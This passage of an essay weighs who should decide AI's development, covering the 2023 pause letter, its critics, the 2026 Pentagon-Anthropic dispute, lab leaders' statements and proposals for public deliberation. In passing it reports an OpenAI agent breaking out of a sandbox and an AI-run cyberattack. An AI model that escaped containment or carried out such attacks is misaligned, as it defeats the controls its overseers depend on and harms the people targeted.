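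Bengio and Harari endorsed something like the claim in their own words. Russell and Allen gave reasons that supported the pause more than the claim, but neither rejected the claim, and both had signed the letter containing it.

### The rival reading

Some of the letter's critics also thought the companies had too much power. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied to FLI in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

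They agreed with FLI that company leaders should not be deciding alone. They listed the concentration of power in a few hands among the main dangers of AI, and they refused to arrange society around whatever "a few privileged individuals" chose to build. They also agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had recommended themselves in 2021.

The four disagreed with FLI about who was responsible. FLI described an out-of-control race and digital minds that nobody could understand. The four thought this language made it sound as if the software were the one acting. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote, in a passage that the digital-ethics writer Per Axbom shared at the time. They added that the race was a set of decisions driven by profit.

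The view that the race consists of company leaders' decisions supports the claim's second premise better than FLI's own defence did. If these leaders are choosing the race's direction, it makes sense to ask who gave them the right, whereas it would be hard to blame them for the direction of a race that nobody controls.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking and the latest scores on the Remote Labor Index show that AI systems now compete with humans, whether or not anyone calls them minds. This weakens the four's position on what the companies were building, since they had dismissed "human-competitive intelligence" as imagined. It doesn't affect what they said about the present. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres complained that FLI had ignored harm already done, such as the poverty-level wages of Kenyan contractors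 who reviewed graphic content to improve ChatGPT.

Their remedy also differs from FLI's. Holding builders accountable mostly means making them answer for harm their products cause. This works well for a stolen image or a biased loan decision, where a court can order compensation, but badly for a catastrophe that no courts would survive. The four could accept that gap because they thought such a catastrophe was a fantasy. Anyone less sure of that also needs to require some form of authorisation in advance.

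The last difference is about who gets heard. The four wanted the people whom AI systems affect most to have a say, including gig workers and artists whose work the companies had used. In May, 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, made a similar demand, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). They criticised the news media for relying on wealthy white men to explain the dangers of AI. In their letter, they wrote that the risks are already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of racism in border management.

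In a 2023 editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. It quoted Amba Kak, AI Now's director, who said that letters by tech-industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The criticism only partly fits the pause letter, because FLI's staff wrote it and many academics signed it. But an economist who studies institutions could only sign the finished text, and a content moderator in Nairobi would have had no obvious way to influence it.

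FLI could correctly reply that the phrase "unelected tech leaders" excludes nobody else from the decision, but the phrase also doesn't specify who should be included. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, later gave an answer in the institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, saying that the public should have a voice in "whether and under what conditions" AI gets used.

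Giving most weight to the people most affected is easiest to defend when those people can be identified. Illustrators, for example, know that image generators threaten their income, and a union can speak for them. Loss of control over AI would affect everyone, so there is no distinct group to give more weight to.

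## Who should decide instead

Instead of leaving these choices to company leaders, FLI wanted the labs and independent experts to write safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Governments would impose a moratorium only if the labs failed to pause quickly. FLI's first choice was therefore a group of engineers, safety researchers and auditors who were also unelected, some of whom would work for the leaders it had just ruled out.

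The pause is fairly easy to reconcile with the claim that unelected tech leaders should not decide, because a lab that holds back leaves the choice open for others. The protocols are harder to reconcile, because whoever wrote them would decide what counted as "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and therefore when it was acceptable to train stronger systems and how much risk everyone else had to bear.

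FLI could reply that in March 2023 there was hardly anyone else to ask, since a new regulator takes years to set up and the people who understood the models mostly worked at the labs. This is reasonable as an emergency arrangement. Engineers draft building codes too, and people accept this because a legislature or council then adopts the code and can change it. The letter calls for new regulators but doesn't give them the job of approving the protocols.

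### Competent or elected

Some people who shared FLI's fears thought the claim was wrong about what matters. In an online discussion of the letter, one reader who liked the idea of a six-month pause refused to sign, partly because of this claim. The reader didn't think the problem with tech leaders was that they were unelected. The reader would ideally want someone both competent and elected, but would choose competence if forced to pick, and thought tech leaders often had better judgment than people in government, citing the handling of Covid as a warning. The reader added that one can at least argue with the head of a lab, whereas in many bureaucracies nobody has the power to do anything differently.

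A related worry is regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, raised it in November 2025, after Anthropic announced that it had thwarted a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. When a US senator expressed alarm, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and who hoped to see open-source models "regulated out of existence", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*. LeCun was not a neutral observer, since Meta had released open models, but the risk he described is real in most regulated industries.

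The usual reply is that elections are worth having even if they don't produce better judgment. Voters can remove a government that handles AI badly, and courts can overturn an unlawful order. The public has no similar control over a chief executive, however competent, and the next head of the same lab may be incompetent. Relying on competent leaders also requires someone to choose them. At present investors and customers do that, mostly by rewarding people who are good at building and selling AI.

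This reply doesn't cover mistakes that nobody can undo, which is where the case for asking permission first was strongest. Correction takes time, and if an elected government makes a decision that causes a loss of control, the next election can't reverse it. For such decisions, the reader was right to care so much about judgment. But this is a reason to demand competence as well as authorisation, and it doesn't establish that company leaders are competent enough.

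### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In February 2026, an authorised official and a company leader clashed over who should decide. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. According to *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026), the department's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday 27 February to comply or lose the money. Hegseth had said in January that his department's AI would "not be woke" and would "work for us".

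Officials also threatened Anthropic with worse than a lost contract, warning that they could label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to get more authority over its products without its approval, according to two anonymous sources in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one of them a senior Pentagon official. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous for the military to rely on and the second as too useful to do without.

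A day before the deadline, Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use, as Fortune reported. The company refused to let the department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. The government cancelled the contract and applied the supply-chain label, according to a Fortune commentary by a former Federal Trade Commission official. Thompson (2026) notes in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* that the government typically reserves the label for Chinese companies it suspects of spying.

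People disagreed about the order's scope. The host on WBUR (2026) took it to mean that the military would refuse to deal with any company that did business with Anthropic, and said the Pentagon had given itself about six months to stop using Claude. According to *The future we feared is already here*, a column in the Oman Observer, Anthropic said the letter it received only stopped contractors from using Claude in their defence work. The column adds that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

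Hegseth has a much stronger claim than Amodei to be authorised to decide. He wasn't elected either, but an elected president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him. Yet many people who distrust tech leaders would prefer Amodei's answer on mass surveillance to Hegseth's, which is decent evidence for the competence objection. But if a chief executive had cut off the army's software halfway through a war that most voters supported, because he disapproved of the war, many of the same people would want the government to prevail.

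The argument from accountability is weaker here than one might hope. Courts could review the label and Congress could pass a law on surveillance, but neither could do much in the few days Hegseth allowed. Voters had to wait eight months for the midterm elections, and Hegseth wasn't on the ballot. Voters also can't count on elections to correct a decision to allow domestic mass surveillance, because a government that can watch its critics closely can make itself harder to remove.

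The scope of each man's decision also matters. Amodei decided only what Anthropic would sell, not whether the American government would spy on its citizens, and the department could look for another supplier. A refusal like that needs little authority. Hegseth was likewise entitled to stop buying from Anthropic. Punishing the company for its refusal needed more authority, and the Oman Observer column called his legal authority to destroy Anthropic doubtful. If the column is right, Hegseth exceeded his powers even though he was validly appointed. So "let the government decide" is incomplete without legal limits on what the government may decide, like those that judges and central bankers already work under.

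### Company leaders who agree

Long before this, the heads of the leading labs had begun making a claim similar to the letter's. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sundar Pichai was asked on a podcast, two days after the letter's launch, why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to pause. He said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He favoured regulation, provided governments did it well, but didn't back a moratorium, and Google continued its AI development.

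Later in 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the public should democratically set the limits of very powerful systems, The Decoder reported. They were much less keen on letting the public reject superintelligence altogether. Their *Governance of superintelligence* argued that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

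Amodei went furthest, saying in a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of people at a few companies were making these decisions. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* notes that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Three months later, Amodei said in an interview that power had concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

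On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how society would make that decision.

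OpenAI prefers to measure models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But his paper *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) warned that the score has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A lab could presumably stay within such a limit and still make its models more capable at that stage. Two competitors are discussing which of their activities a limit should count, and the public has no part in the discussion.

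All this agreement seems to have done little to change who decides. The June 2026 export controls took a decision away from Anthropic, but they had nothing to do with Amodei's discomfort. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September after an agent broke out of a sandbox, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. That is better evidence than the Mythos case that a lab can stop training on its own. But OpenAI made that decision itself and was equally free to resume.

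A chief executive can't hand over decisions about AI if nobody else is ready to make them. Amodei can only support laws, and he has done so. He opposed a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and in February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation. Investors in OpenAI back opposing groups. The leaders who say that voters should decide, or their investors, are therefore also paying to influence what voters decide. Companies in other industries do this too, but it makes the leaders' concession less generous than it sounds.

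A lab can let outsiders examine its work without waiting for a law. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers, and this may well be true. METR was at least free to disclose that the redactions existed.

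Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If it does, outsiders will know much more, but they will still have access only because the company chose to give it to them.

### From "unelected" to "pacing"

Later open letters and statements have been no clearer about who should decide. FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence required public "buy-in", which is something like a veto, but FLI didn't explain how anyone would know when the public had bought in. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 objected to unaccountable institutions. "Unaccountable" suits the 2023 letter's argument better than "unelected", because it excludes central bankers, who are unelected but accountable, and can apply to a government department.

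In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act. Their appeal gave a role to tech leaders, who the 2023 letter had said should not decide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the 2026 appeal mentions society only as a beneficiary.

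The same month, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had talked to many of them said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

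FLI had wanted the labs to act first, and governments to step in only if the labs didn't. The employees wanted governments to act first, because they thought no company or country could safely slow down alone. Antitrust law may be another reason. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust problems, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel. If so, the voluntary pause proposed in 2023 might have needed government approval anyway.

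But the employees asked for a way to slow AI development without saying who should control it. Another OpenAI signatory, Jason Wolfe, did write in a comment that democratic processes should set the pace, and that this is impossible unless the public and policymakers know what is happening inside the labs. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints both comments and the full text. Asking Washington also leaves out most of the people affected, even if the effort is international. Nor was Washington an encouraging example in July. Nolan describes an administration that had spent two months restricting and releasing models "with few rules or transparency".

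### Polls

If the public should have a say, polls are one way to learn its views. Americans have tended to tell pollsters that they are more worried than excited about AI.

These poll results count against the view that the public has quietly consented to the present pace, and they suggest that FLI's condition of strong public buy-in isn't close to being met in the United States. But a poll gives nobody the authority to slow AI down, and no official has to act on the result. Respondents also aren't choosing between policies. Someone who is worried might want a six-month pause, a permanent ban or just fewer chatbots at the bank, and they don't have to weigh a slower pace against, say, a later cancer drug. American polls also leave out people in other countries, although the models are sold nearly everywhere.

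### Asking a billion users

Landemore, who works at Yale and Oxford, has a more ambitious plan, which she published in August 2026. It has three stages, each slower and more thorough than the last:

1. AI models consult people all over the world online and produce, within months, a short draft of what most of them want AI to do and never do.
2. Participants discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderators, and correct it.
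3. Citizens' assemblies meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly approves, amends or replaces the result.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a question together and make recommendations. Landemore would prefer to start with assemblies, but she fears there isn't time. A faster global deliberation would have to reach a huge number of people at once, which the AI companies can do. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta reports a similar figure for its assistant. She therefore argues that the people best placed to organise a global deliberation may be the heads of the AI companies rather than heads of government.

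Under this proposal, unelected tech leaders would run the consultation on whether they should make the decisions. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", since chatbot users may not represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers have values of their own. The Economist compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any of those societies. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

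Her main defence is that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations kept the constitutions but corrected the exclusion. This is true, but the correction often took more than a century. The precedent is reassuring for rules about how a chatbot should talk, but much less so for a decision that might leave nobody able to correct anything.

The companies' own experiments give some idea of what they would ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. The model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. OpenAI paid ten teams to prototype ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries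 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and later held two smaller forums on generative AI.

These are respectable efforts, and they suggest that ordinary people can handle the subject. But as Landemore describes them, they dealt with how to collect opinions or how a product should behave, not whether a company should train its next model. The companies could also ignore the answers. In January 2026, a small team at Anthropic rewrote the principles for Claude, with help from a few outside experts and the model.

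Landemore compares the document she hopes for to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for violating. Such a document could be useful, though it would still fall short of authorisation. In Ireland, one of her examples, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, but parliament then called a referendum, and voters made the decision in 2018. A company with a billion users can roughly copy the assembly, but it has no power to call a referendum.
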